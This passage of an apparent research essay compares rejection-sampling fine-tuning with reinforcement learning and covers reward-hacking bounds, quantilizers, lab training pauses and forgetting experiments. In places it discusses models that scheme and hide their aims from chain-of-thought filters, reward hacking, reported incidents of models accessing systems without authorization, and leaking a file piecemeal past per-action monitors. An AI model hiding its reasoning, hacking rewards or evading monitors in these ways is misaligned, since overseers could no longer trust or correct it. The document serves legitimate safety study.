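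Developers could instead have a filter read the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and discard anything suspicious. This would remove schemers that write down their aims but favour schemers that keep their aims out of the text. Anthropic tries hard to avoid training on its models' chain of thought, for fear that this teaches them to hide how they actually reason. Filtering on the reasoning before supervised fine-tuning could have the same effect.

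*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and other colleagues, considers whether fine-tuning on human feedback might leave a pretrained model a predictor, now of the kind of text people approve of, or might turn it into an agent with goals of its own. One fully fitted round of RFT gives the probabilities we would expect under the first, more hopeful possibility, because the accepted samples follow the model's original distribution, restricted to approved answers. But very different internal computations can produce the same probabilities, so this does not settle which kind of system the model has become.

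### Using the same equation for reassurance

The identity is symmetric, so it cannot show that RFT is dangerous unless there is separate evidence that reinforcement learning is. Someone who believes filtered imitation is mild can use the same identity to conclude that reinforcement learning with binary rewards is mild too. Christiano's comments include both kinds of reasoning. He warns that expert iteration can lead to reward hacking, but he also considers process-based reinforcement learning about as safe as imitation.

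Anthropic's experiment provides some separate evidence, though it doesn't strongly favour either starting point. The model trained on hackable environments behaved badly. The production models had also been through reinforcement learning, but in environments the company had tried to repair, and they did not behave as badly in the same simulations. This fits the view that the verifier matters most, but not the view that reinforcement learning alone is enough to produce the worst behaviour.

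"Whatever the loss" is also too strong if taken literally, since dividing the loss by length and changing the sampling schedule both altered how far the hack spread in the program-writing example. The filter determines which answers training can reinforce, but other choices affect how strongly it reinforces each one.

The identity can't be used to estimate how likely a model is to scheme. Carlsmith estimated the probability at roughly 25% for models that have goals, understand their situation and go through standard training. In the post that started the exchange with Cohen, Christiano ties deceptive alignment to the complexity of the model that developers optimize end to end. If he is right, a large model trained with RFT could be more likely to scheme than a small one trained with REINFORCE.

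Harmful behaviour can also occur without any sign of scheming. Anthropic later assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. It found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. It did find reckless behaviour and biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that it was on the real internet. It could not identify a single root cause in training. Biased reasoning appeared in some reinforcement-learning runs but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the graders were not directly rewarding it.

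### Rules and pauses that name reinforcement learning

The wording of a rule matters if two methods with different names can produce the same update. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work after models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and both described at least part of the pause in terms of reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in "reinforcement learning (RL) training" on the latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI also kept its largest planned RL run on hold. Separately, it had stopped frontier models in its research clusters from generating outputs in runs where they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. *Path to Astra* (2026), published two weeks later, describes the pause more broadly as covering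 "certain frontier training" and reports that the large run restarted on August 28.

Anthropic paused "higher-risk RL environments" for several weeks on models it had not yet released. None of these posts mentions RFT or any other fine-tuning on filtered outputs, so we can't tell from them whether the pauses covered it.

For a model that uses tools, RFT has two stages that a rule might treat differently. The model first acts in an environment to produce samples, and the developers then fine-tune it on a saved file. The table applies the published wording to each stage. It includes OpenAI's proposed change to SB 53, California's frontier AI law, from *Pacing our model development*.

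| Measure | Sampling with tools | Fine-tuning on accepted samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement-learning training | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI's pause in generating outputs | Included if the run is in a research cluster and can execute code or use tools with internet access | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's new monitoring | Included for Astra, its newest model; for slightly older models, the rule names only reinforcement learning and evaluations | Not mentioned |
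| Anthropic's pause in higher-risk environments | Unclear if the samples are for supervised fine-tuning | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's proposal to monitor models "during training and evaluation" | Depends on whether sampling counts as training | Included |

Whether the gaps matter depends on the purpose of a pause. Anthropic told Axios that it wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). These measures protect against a model's actions. Sampling for RFT can be as dangerous in this respect as sampling for reinforcement learning, whereas fine-tuning on a saved file involves no actions. The four Claude incidents happened during evaluations, when no training was under way. A rule meant to contain models should therefore mention tool use explicitly, as OpenAI's monitoring rule for Astra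 does.

If the purpose of a pause is to stop models from learning bad behaviour, fine-tuning matters too. A model fine-tuned on a hacked run that got past the verifier can learn to hack, even if the developers call that stage supervised learning. Pausing only reinforcement learning would leave this risk in place unless the developers also withheld the samples from fine-tuning.

A rule could close that gap by covering any training on a model's outputs selected or weighted by a score. It would apply to REINFORCE, GRPO and RFT, and to the older practice of fine-tuning on the best of 10 to 30 answers. It would also apply to training where a filter only removes garbled text or answers in the wrong language, so it would burden a lot of training that few people consider dangerous.

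Another option is to regulate the verifier. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated the flagged ones only after repairs. In a later review, it found that people had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors. Requiring developers to test environments this way would help RFT as much as reinforcement learning, provided the requirement also covered environments used only to collect training examples.

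## The view that safety depends on how much selection is applied

A rule that covers all training on filtered outputs applies equally to a filter that removes garbled text and one that passes only one answer in a thousand. Some people would rather judge a training method by how much it can change the model. For RFT, a simple formula gives the maximum change.

### Would less reinforcement learning be safer?

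Leong (2024) asked on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk, *Does reducing the amount of RL for a given capability level make AI safer?* Holding capability fixed rules out the easy answer that a model with less training is safer because it can do less.

The contributor porby replied that "reinforcement learning" is too broad a category to be informative, because with a suitable reward, such as Wu and colleagues' weighted reward for a word-for-word match, it can produce the same gradients as supervised learning. porby focuses instead on how tightly the reward constrains the optimizer, the process that searches for parameters that score well. For example, a two-legged robot could be trained to climb a mountain 15 kilometres away. If it gets a reward only at the summit and training somehow works, it may have learned almost any way of getting there, such as exploiting an error in the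 physics simulator to launch itself across the world. If every small misplacement of a toe affects its reward, it will probably learn to walk.

Porby doesn't think this justifies banning reinforcement learning. A model that almost never reaches the reward gets almost no gradient, so training on rare rewards works only if something else guides the search, such as knowledge the model already has. That guidance also limits what the model is likely to learn.

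Steven Byrnes, another participant, thought a system could have enough guidance to learn and still find solutions its programmers never imagined. His example was MuZero, a program that learns to play board games. Nobody could work out its chess strategies in advance by reading its source code. Porby agreed, but thought people could still rule out some outcomes, such as MuZero learning to deceive its developers about chess.

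Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the kind of reinforcement learning matters more than the amount. He would avoid rewards that teach a model clever strategies humans wouldn't think of or understand, and outcome-based rewards that the model fakes in a non-trivial fraction of cases. He was much less worried about a person rating a whole run by how good it looks, even though a model might learn to flatter that person. He also pointed out that useful behaviour needs some selection from somewhere, whatever the training method.

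### How far one round can raise an answer's probability

Let π₀ be the model before a round of RFT, and let p be its pass rate on a prompt. If the developers train until the model reproduces the proportions among the accepted samples, the new model is

π₁(y) = R(y) π₀(y) / p

Since R is at most 1, no answer's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/p. Now give every answer a harm c(y), which can be zero but not negative. The average harm then obeys the same limit:

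Σ π₁(y) c(y) ≤ (1/p) × Σ π₀(y) c(y)

This holds for any harm function, so the developers can calculate the limit from the pass rate without knowing which answers are harmful.

In the program-writing example, the pass rate is 0.25, so one round can raise the hack's probability at most fourfold. It rises by that full amount, from 5% to 20%, because the hack always passes the tests. An optimizer that could put all the probability on any one passing answer could raise the hack to 100%, a twentyfold increase. The difference is larger for rarer hacks. One that starts at one in a million could reach only four in a million under the 1/p limit, but 100% without it.

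Any model that always passes must raise at least one answer's probability by a factor of 1/p or more. If every approved answer's probability rose by a smaller factor, the probabilities would add up to less than 1. A full fit multiplies each approved answer's probability by exactly 1/p, so no model that always passes can have a smaller maximum increase.

Training code can easily exceed the limit. In the example, dividing each program's loss by its length did so, increasing the short hack about fourteenfold. Small steps on fresh samples can also exceed it, because the most common approved answer becomes more common relative to the others.

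The limit also gives the KL divergence from the starting model. Every answer the new model can produce has the same ratio π₁(y)/π₀(y) = 1/p, so

KL(π₁ ‖ π₀) = Σ π₁(y) log(1/p) = log(1/p)

The base-2 logarithm of the inverse pass rate is one way to measure the selection that Greenblatt thinks has to come from somewhere. It gives 2 bits for a pass rate of one quarter and about 10 bits for a pass rate of one in a thousand.

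But more selection is not always more harmful. Let h be the probability that the starting model gives a harmful answer that passes. After a full fit, the share of harmful answers is exactly h/p, which is 0.05/0.25 = 20% in the example. If better tests catch half of the hacks, the pass rate falls to 0.225 and the limit rises from 4 to 4.4, but the hack's share falls to 0.025/0.225, or 11%. A verifier that accepts only a word-for-word copy of a good human answer may have a tiny pass rate, but it lets nothing harmful through.

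Porby's robot is a similar case. A reward that checks every toe is very selective but leaves little room for unexpected behavior. Porby is concerned about what gets through the filter, but the pass rate only measures how strongly the filter selects.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor had already studied this kind of limit in a 2016 paper on quantilizers, a proposed type of AI agent. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, ranks the actions by a utility function, and picks at random from the top fraction, for example the top 10%. Taylor intended this as a safer alternative to an agent that always takes the highest-ranked action, which may rank highest only because of a mistake in the utility function.

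*New paper* (2015), an announcement from MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, gives her main result. Choosing from the top 10% of actions causes at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as choosing from the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much. Among all strategies that stay within such a limit no matter how harmful each action is, a quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility.

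When a quantilizer's utility is a reward of 0 or 1 and its fraction equals the pass rate, the top fraction is exactly the set of accepted answers. A fully fitted round of RFT is therefore a quantilizer with the old model as its base distribution. This makes RFT close to a practical quantilizer, although *Quantilization*, LessWrong's wiki entry, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

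A similar limit applies to methods that keep the best of K answers. The kept answer must be one of the K drawn, so selection can raise any answer's probability at most K-fold, even if the reward model ranks answers badly. The Llama 3 team drew 10 to 30 answers per prompt, so a model that fully fit one round of selected answers could have multiplied average harm by at most 10 to 30.

In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. Each quantilizer ranked recordings of human play by a flawed reward and imitated the highest-ranked ones. This is close to RFT, except that people produced the samples. In one task, the reward measured how far a hopping robot leaned forward, although the designer wanted the robot to stay upright and travel. A reinforcement learner trained on this reward leaned forward and fell over.

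The quantilizers achieved better true scores than the reinforcement learners in all three tasks, but they beat plain imitation of all the recordings in only one. In that task, hopping, imitating the top 1% was substantially better than imitating everything, but larger fractions made little difference. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. One of these was a pinball game, the only task for which Taylor's guarantee held. The guarantee limits the damage from a bad reward, but it doesn't ensure that selection will help.

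### KL penalties as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, reach much the same formula from a different starting point. They consider reinforcement learning that maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The best possible policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, the exponential of the reward plays the role of evidence, and π* is the posterior, the updated distribution. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for whole runs of an agent.

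For strict requirements, such as a chatbot that must never curse, Korbak and colleagues remove the forbidden outputs and rescale the probabilities of the rest. The result is the distribution of accepted samples, R(y)π₀(y)/p. In Bayesian terms, this is the probability of each answer given that it passed.

A penalty with rewards of 0 and 1 gives a milder version of the same update. In the program-writing example, the best policies are:

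| Strength of penalty (β) | Correct program | Hack | Failing program | Increase in hack's probability | KL from starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 9.5% | 52% | 1.9 times | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 14% | 29% | 2.8 times | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 3.9 times | 1.27 |
| Approaching 0 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 4 times | 1.39 |

However weak the penalty, the fully optimized policy stays within the 1/p limit.

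Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. Developers can approximate the same target by discarding bad samples when the model answers users, or by changing the model's parameters. A better approximation won't fix a wrong target, such as one that gives the hack a 20% probability.

They also argue that this kind of reinforcement learning works because of the KL term, not because it maximizes reward. Without the term, the model collapses onto a few high-reward outputs, whereas some methods that match a target distribution work well without reinforcement learning. But collapse matters less when only the best answer counts. They acknowledge that this may be true of translation, though they value a spread of answers there too, because it shows how uncertain the model is.

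An explicit KL penalty may matter less than how far the model moves in training. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, adding the penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. It cites a finding that, at the same distance, the penalty raises the reward model's score but doesn't produce more of what the developers actually want.

Limiting KL divergence is also a weaker safeguard than limiting each answer's probability, because KL divergence is an average over answers. In the example, a policy with the same divergence as a full fit could hack 67% of the time. If the hack had started at a probability of one in a million, a policy with that divergence could use it about 13% of the time, while the 1/p limit would allow at most four times in a million.

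This weakness can matter when the reward has no upper limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider rewards with heavy-tailed errors, where extremely large errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. They prove that some policies can then get arbitrarily high reward despite a KL penalty, while being no more useful than the starting model. If the errors are light-tailed, weakening the penalty enough makes the best policy arbitrarily useful. The reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be. A verifier that gives only 0 or 1 can't produce unlimited reward, so the heavy-tailed result doesn't apply to it directly.

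### Hard prompts, repeated rounds and long runs

If the model passes a prompt half the time, fully fitting the passing samples can at most double the harm. If it passes one time in a thousand, the harm can increase up to 1,000-fold. Suppose the model solves a hard problem honestly once in 2,000 attempts and hacks the tests equally often. After one round of training that fully fits the passing samples, it hacks the tests half the time. Developers who want to teach a model something new usually need prompts it often fails, so the limit is weakest on the prompts that are most useful for training.

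*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post that proposes building a quantilizer by sampling from a language model, concludes that quantilizing increases a model's danger about as much as its power. For example, if developers want a biological research plan from a model that imitates people, mild selection returns a good biologist's plan, but very strong selection might return the work of a biologist more capable than any alive, or of a deceptive AI pretending to be one. A commenter replied that quantilizers were only supposed to be safer than agents built some other way, not safer than the model they sample from.

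Repeated rounds multiply the limit if the filter gets stricter each time. Running the same filter again after a full fit changes nothing, because every answer already passes. But suppose the developers adjust the filter each round so that it always passes a quarter of the current model's answers. After ten rounds, an answer's probability can have risen by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million, so an answer that was one in a million at the start could become the model's usual one. The KL divergence from the original model is then 10 × log 4, or about 13.9.

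A single round that applied all ten filters together would produce the same distribution, but it would need about a million samples for each accepted answer. Ten separate rounds would each need about four samples per accepted answer, or 40 in total. Extreme selection is impractical in one round because it needs so many samples, and training between rounds avoids most of that sampling.

A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggested feeding a model's outputs back into its training so that its representation of good biology research gradually improves. The commenter wasn't sure this would be safer than asking for superhuman work directly. The author thought it somewhat better but not very comforting, since a series of small improvements could still lead from an average human to a dangerous model.

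Long agent runs have the same problem if an overseer filters each action separately. If the overseer approves half of the proposed actions at each of 20 steps, a model fully fitted to the approved actions can become about a million times likelier to produce a particular run, whereas filtering complete runs and passing half of them can at most double that run's probability. According to MIRI, Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Harm can come from a combination of actions that each look ordinary, such as sending out a secret file a few characters at a time. Checking each action may still be safer overall, but the 1/p limit gives less assurance.

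### What the limit leaves out

The limit applies only to the prompts in the training file, and only if the model fits the accepted samples exactly. A real network learns from a finite number of samples and then answers prompts it has never seen. The derivation does not rule out that training on unit tests could make some other behaviour a thousand times more likely when the model is used as an email assistant. Carey gives a similar warning about his quantilizers, which only approximated the distribution the theorem describes.

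The limit also counts harms but ignores benefits. Suppose each hack later takes an engineer 15 hours to debug, while each failing program saves one hour because someone reads the code and finds an unrelated bug. For the original model, these cancel out (0.05 × 15 = 0.75 × 1), so a reviewer who measured only the average side effect would find none. After a full fit, the failing programs are gone and the average loss is 0.20 × 15 = 3 hours per answer. Carey extends Taylor's guarantee to cases like this, and his formula gives exactly 3 hours as the worst possible loss if no answer has a hidden benefit above one hour. If hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

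All of this is relative to the starting model, which may not faithfully copy trustworthy people. Cohen and colleagues propose starting instead from a "pessimistic" imitator. With high probability, it never gives an action more probability than the human demonstrator would, and it asks for help with the remaining probability. If RFT started from such a model and counted requests for help as failures, a full fit could raise an action's probability to at most 1/p times its probability under the human. However, people may have to keep answering the model's requests, and there may be no useful policy close to such a cautious one.

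Keeping the multiple small does little to ensure safety when one bad act would be a catastrophe. If a model would do something catastrophic in one answer out of a billion, and people ask it for ten million answers, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.01. If training multiplies the rate by 1,000, the expected number is 10. Developers couldn't rule this out by testing the original model, because they would need about three billion harmless answers to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a billion.

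### Less selection or a smarter model

Greenblatt's main reservation about cutting back on reinforcement learning is that developers might then need a smarter model to do the same useful work. He thinks much of the danger grows with how smart the model is, so this could cancel out the benefit. *Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes getting useful work from a model that only predicts text, and he suspects this would need a dramatically smarter model than ordinary reinforcement learning would.

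The 1/p limit captures part of this trade-off. Suppose a small model passes a set of tasks 1% of the time and gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts. After one fully fitted round, at most 0.1% of its answers are harmful. A larger model passes half the time but gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, so its limit is 0.2%. The small model has the lower limit even though its training selects 50 times as strongly. If the larger model had started with the small model's harm rate, its limit would be only 0.002%.

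These figures are invented, and they give every harmful answer the same weight. A smarter model might do more damage with each harmful answer, or it might have learned to hide its aims from the people measuring its harm rate.

Greenblatt doesn't think developers should cut all reinforcement learning equally. He expects them to use too much of the dangerous kinds and perhaps too little of the safer ones, such as having people judge a model's work step by step. Judging work this way takes a lot of skilled human labour, and companies may find it easier to train a bigger model.

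## What fresh samples and failed samples change in practice

The argument that RFT and policy gradient are one kind of training relies on averaging over fresh samples. In practice, RFT usually takes many steps on one saved set of samples and discards failed answers, whereas GRPO keeps drawing new samples and penalizes failures. If these differences lead to very different models, the shared gradient is a poor guide to real training runs. Several experiments help separate the effect of fresh samples from that of failed ones.

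### Fresh samples without the failures

Xiong and colleagues kept sampling from the current model and varied how training used the incorrect answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on math problems from a collection of about 860,000. In each iteration, the current model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 problems, and they updated the model more than once on that batch. RAFT trained only on the correct answers. RAFT++ did too, but added importance weights and clipping, which their versions of REINFORCE and GRPO also used. The scores below are average accuracies on three math benchmarks.

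| Method | Use of failed answers | Qwen, 7B | Llama, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | Discards them | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | Discards them | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE, rewards of +1 and −1 | Penalizes them | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Penalizes them | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Penalizes them, except on prompts where every answer fails | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ came within 0.2 points of GRPO on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama without training on failed answers. The scores have no error bars, so gaps this small may be noise. Plain RAFT, which lacks importance weights and clipping, was 4.0 and 2.5 points behind GRPO. This suggests that these two techniques, which either method can use, matter more here than failed answers do. Importance weights helped only when combined with clipping, and adding them alone made RAFT worse.

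The formula for REINFORCE in this table differs from that of RAFT++ only in giving failures a reward of −1 instead of 0. Penalizing failures therefore lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on Qwen and 3.4 on Llama.

GRPO penalizes failures too, but without this loss. To find out why, Xiong and colleagues added parts of GRPO to REINFORCE one at a time, using the Llama model. The largest improvement came from removing prompts on which all four answers were wrong. Neither removing prompts with four correct answers nor dividing by the standard deviation did much. GRPO ignores all-wrong prompts because it gives every answer to them a weight of zero.

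All-wrong prompts do not push the average update in a bad direction. With fresh samples and rewards of +1 and −1, the average update on a prompt is 2∇p. If the trainer skips the prompt whenever all four answers fail, the average becomes

(2 − (1 − p)³) ∇p

which points the same way. At a pass rate of 1%, the trainer would skip the prompt 96% of the time but lose only about half of the average update. Most of what the skipped answers add is noise, which fits the paper's suggestion that their high variance is to blame.

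Subtracting the average reward also gives all-wrong prompts a weight of zero, but this change alone did not improve REINFORCE. Ignoring all-wrong prompts may therefore be only part of the reason for GRPO's advantage, and RFT ignores them too.

Failures seem to matter more on some tasks than on others. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with a version of REINFORCE that gives failures a reward of 0, using fresh samples for both. On a test of instruction following, GRPO raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 18.4 points and REINFORCE raised it by 17.8. On Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles, the gains were 60.4 points with GRPO and 7.5 with REINFORCE. GRPO also gives extra weight to prompts that the model rarely solves, so the comparison doesn't show how much of this gap comes from the failures.

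### One saved draw or three hundred

Xiong and colleagues' RAFT resamples far more often than most RFT does. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) tested the more common form of RFT, in which the model writes all its answers before training starts. The task was synthetic, with whole-number answers. In a typical problem, the model has to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the multiples of 8, square them, reverse the digits of each square and find the median.

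Chaudhry trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added parameters. There were three sets of training prompts, and each method trained on each set three times with different random seeds:

- **Easy:** 100 problems that the starting model solved at least six times out of eight.
- **Mixed:** 100 problems, about a third each easy, medium and hard.
- **Curated:** the 73 mixed problems that the model solved at least once but not every time.

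For RFT, the starting model generated 192 answers to each prompt, and the trainer made several passes over the correct ones. For GRPO, the current model generated eight answers to each of eight prompts at every one of 300 steps. Both methods therefore had 19,200 answers on the easy and mixed sets, but RFT had only 14,016 on the curated set. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length for RFT on each set but used a single published recipe for GRPO, so poor tuning of RFT is unlikely to explain a GRPO lead.

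Another version, iterated RFT, ran three rounds on the curated prompts and sampled from the latest model before each round. The table gives differences in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | 300 test problems like those in training | 200 unfamiliar problems |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated RFT over one round, curated | +3.2 (0.2 to 6.2) | +0.3 (−3.5 to 3.8) |
| GRPO over iterated RFT, curated | +7.7 (3.7 to 11.7) | +2.7 (−2.2 to 7.3) |
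| GRPO over one round, curated | +10.9 (6.7 to 15.1) | +3.0 (−2.5 to 8.5) |
| GRPO over one round, easy | +8.4 (4.8 to 12.1) | +8.3 (3.7 to 13.0) |
| GRPO over one round, mixed | +9.2 (4.8 to 13.7) | +3.5 (−2.0 to 9.0) |

Resampling two more times closed about 30% of the gap on the curated prompts. Even that share is uncertain, because iterated RFT also took more training steps than one round (1,963 against 1,664) and trained on more accepted samples. In addition, re-evaluating the same model on a different machine moved its score by up to 2.3 points, not much less than the 3.2-point gain.

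The remaining 7.7 points have several possible causes. GRPO learned from failures and compared answers to the same prompt. It also refreshed its samples 300 times instead of 3, used a learning rate five times as high, and had more answers to learn from. The number of answers probably matters least, because GRPO led by similar amounts on the easy and mixed sets, where both methods had 19,200. The effect of the learning rate is harder to judge. On the easy and mixed sets, single-round RFT did best in tuning at GRPO's learning rate but still trailed GRPO. On the curated set, it did best at the lower rate, which Chaudhry reused for iterated RFT without separate tuning.

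Prompt weighting may also explain the gap between RFT and GRPO. RFT kept every correct answer, so hard problems made up 34 of the 100 mixed prompts but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 accepted samples. GRPO gives rare successes more weight, and most of its gain on the mixed and curated sets came from hard problems. The starting model solved 29% of the hard test problems, the RFT models solved 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models solved 41% to 58%. Chaudhry suggests that limiting the number of accepted answers per prompt might narrow the gap. This change would keep the cross-entropy loss.

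Choosing better prompts did not help. Before training began, Chaudhry registered a prediction that the curated set would give RFT most of GRPO's advantage. Instead, RFT scored 2.7 points lower with the curated set than with the mixed one. Eight attempts are a crude test of whether a prompt is useful, though. The filter removed 20 hard problems that the model had failed all eight times, but at least 15 of them had a correct answer among the 192 samples.

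The RFT in this experiment was also unusually weak. The starting model scored 67.3% when it always chose its most likely next token, and the three single-round RFT versions scored between 65.9% and 69.6%. GRPO therefore beat RFT by about as much as it beat the starting model, which had no training on the task. A control run of GRPO with random rewards fell to 47.7%, so GRPO's gain depended on correct rewards.

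The results on unfamiliar problems are harder to interpret. These problems used wider ranges of integers and took six to eight steps, rather than the two to five used in training. GRPO models write longer answers, and the program cut off between 20% and 55% of them at its limit of 4,352 tokens and marked them wrong. Chaudhry therefore draws no conclusion from these results. In a later exploratory run with twice the limit, GRPO led iterated RFT by 10.7 points on the unfamiliar problems and 11.9 on the familiar ones, which suggests that its advantage carries over to harder problems. But Chaudhry chose the longer limit after seeing the test results, and between 11% and 31% of GRPO's answers to the unfamiliar problems still exceeded it.

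Xiong et al. and Chaudhry tested different sampling schedules, so their results don't contradict each other. The most useful missing experiment is RFT with 300 refreshes on the counting task. If RFT caught up with GRPO, stale samples would explain the gap. Otherwise, the explanation would have to involve failed samples or the weighting of prompts.

### Training on failures alone

An RFT pipeline deletes failures and trains on successes. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, also tried the reverse, deleting the successes and lowering the probability of the rest. They used 7,500 competition problems from MATH and sampled eight answers per problem from the current model. To measure variety, they counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was correct. A model that repeats one approach gains little from more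 attempts. These are the percentages of MATH test problems that each version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved:

| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 91.7 | 96.3 |

Training on successes alone gave most of the improvement on the first attempt, but with four or more attempts the model did worse than before training. Training on failures alone improved the first attempt slightly more, and with 256 attempts the model did no worse than before training. Training on failures also kept the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probabilities, close to its starting level. Entropy dropped quickly with successes alone and more slowly with PPO and GRPO.

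With fresh samples, the two halves have the same average update, so the difference must come from something the average leaves out. The program-writing example, which has a correct program (A), a hack (B) and a failing program (C), shows one possibility. Lowering the log-probability of a sampled failure pushes the three logits by +0.20, +0.05 and −0.25. Multiplying these by the failure rate gives +0.15, +0.0375 and −0.1875, the same average push as from the successes.

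But individual batches differ. In about 56% of batches of eight, the model writes at least one correct program and no hack. Training on the successes in such a batch lowers B's logit, while training on the failures raises it. With successes alone, whichever approved answer appears gains at the expense of the others, and over many batches one of them can come to dominate. Training on a failure instead raises the other answers in proportion to their current probabilities, whether or not they appeared in the batch. Zhu and colleagues give much the same explanation for single tokens.

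Noise may not be the whole explanation, because their trainer took several steps on each batch, which made some of the samples slightly stale. Either way, their result is a reason not to infer too much from the identity, since two procedures can have the same average update on fresh samples and still produce noticeably different models.

The contrast was sharper with a second model, Qwen3-4B. It can write out long reasoning before it answers, but the researchers trained and tested it with this mode off. Training on failures raised its first-attempt score on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reaches with the mode on. GRPO raised it to 93.9%. Training on successes alone did not improve the model. The researchers think it reinforced the model's already dominant style of answer, whereas the other two methods brought out a stronger ability the model already had.

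Discarding failures doesn't have to reduce variety this much. In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, RAFT++ also lost entropy quickly. It learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed down, and GRPO overtook it. When they raised the upper clipping limit from 0.20 to 0.28, RAFT++ kept more of its entropy and did better late in training, still without learning from failures. Zhu and colleagues found a different compromise, which was to keep the failures and give successes one-tenth of their weight. This matched PPO's 76.6% on the first attempt and solved 96.7% of the problems within 256 attempts.

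The decline was also smaller on the counting task. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the starting model solved 98.0% at least once, the single-round RFT models 94.0% to 96.3%, and the GRPO models 95.7% to 96.7%. Neither method increased the number of problems the model could solve.

### How much the model forgets

Training a model on a new task often makes it worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In theory, supervised training with the cross-entropy loss should cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, provided the target distribution q includes the old skills. Supervised training minimizes KL(q ‖ π), which is large if the model π drops any part of q. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes KL(π ‖ q), which lets the model drop parts of q.

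Chen and colleagues tested this reasoning in a simulation where bell curves stood for skills. When the model was a single curve that had to move towards a new skill, it did forget less under the supervised objective, losing 0.64 of its overlap with the old skill compared with 0.70 under the reinforcement-learning objective. When the model had one curve for each skill, the result reversed. It lost 0.12 under the supervised objective, while the reinforcement-learning objective moved the new skill's curve and left the old skill's curve largely intact. The researchers think the two-curve case is closer to a real language model.

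Experiments on real models show that the source of the answers matters far more than the loss. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions in four ways and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. One method, which they call 1–0 REINFORCE, samples answers from the current model and trains only on the correct ones, so it is RFT with fresh samples. Another, SimPO, trains on pairs of correct and incorrect answers from outside the model.

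| | Fresh answers from the model | Saved answers from outside |
|---|---|---|
| **Successes only** | 1–0 REINFORCE: little forgetting | Supervised fine-tuning: much more |
| **Successes and failures** | GRPO: little forgetting | SimPO: much more |

Changing the source of the answers greatly affected how much the models forgot, but adding failures hardly mattered. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with larger models and other tasks. The table shows the average number of points the models lost on tasks outside their training, so a negative number means a small improvement.

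| Training | Llama 8B: instructions | Llama 8B: knowledge | Llama 8B: Countdown | Qwen 7B: instructions | Qwen 7B: knowledge | Qwen 7B: Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers from a 70B model | 27.8 | 38.5 | 36.4 | 5.6 | 14.6 | 29.2 |
| REINFORCE, rewards of 0 and 1 | 7.7 | −0.1 | −0.8 | 2.9 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| GRPO | 3.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

A KL penalty doesn't explain the advantage of fresh samples. GRPO caused about as little forgetting without the penalty as with it, except when the Llama models were trained on instruction following.

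### Forgetting and KL divergence

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far the model moves on the new task. They measured this distance as KL(π₀ ‖ π), averaged over prompts from that task, where π₀ is the original model and π is the trained one. They built a small image test so that they could train many models to completion. A network first learned to recognize handwritten digits and items of clothing. It then trained only on digits, with any even label counted as correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd digit. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

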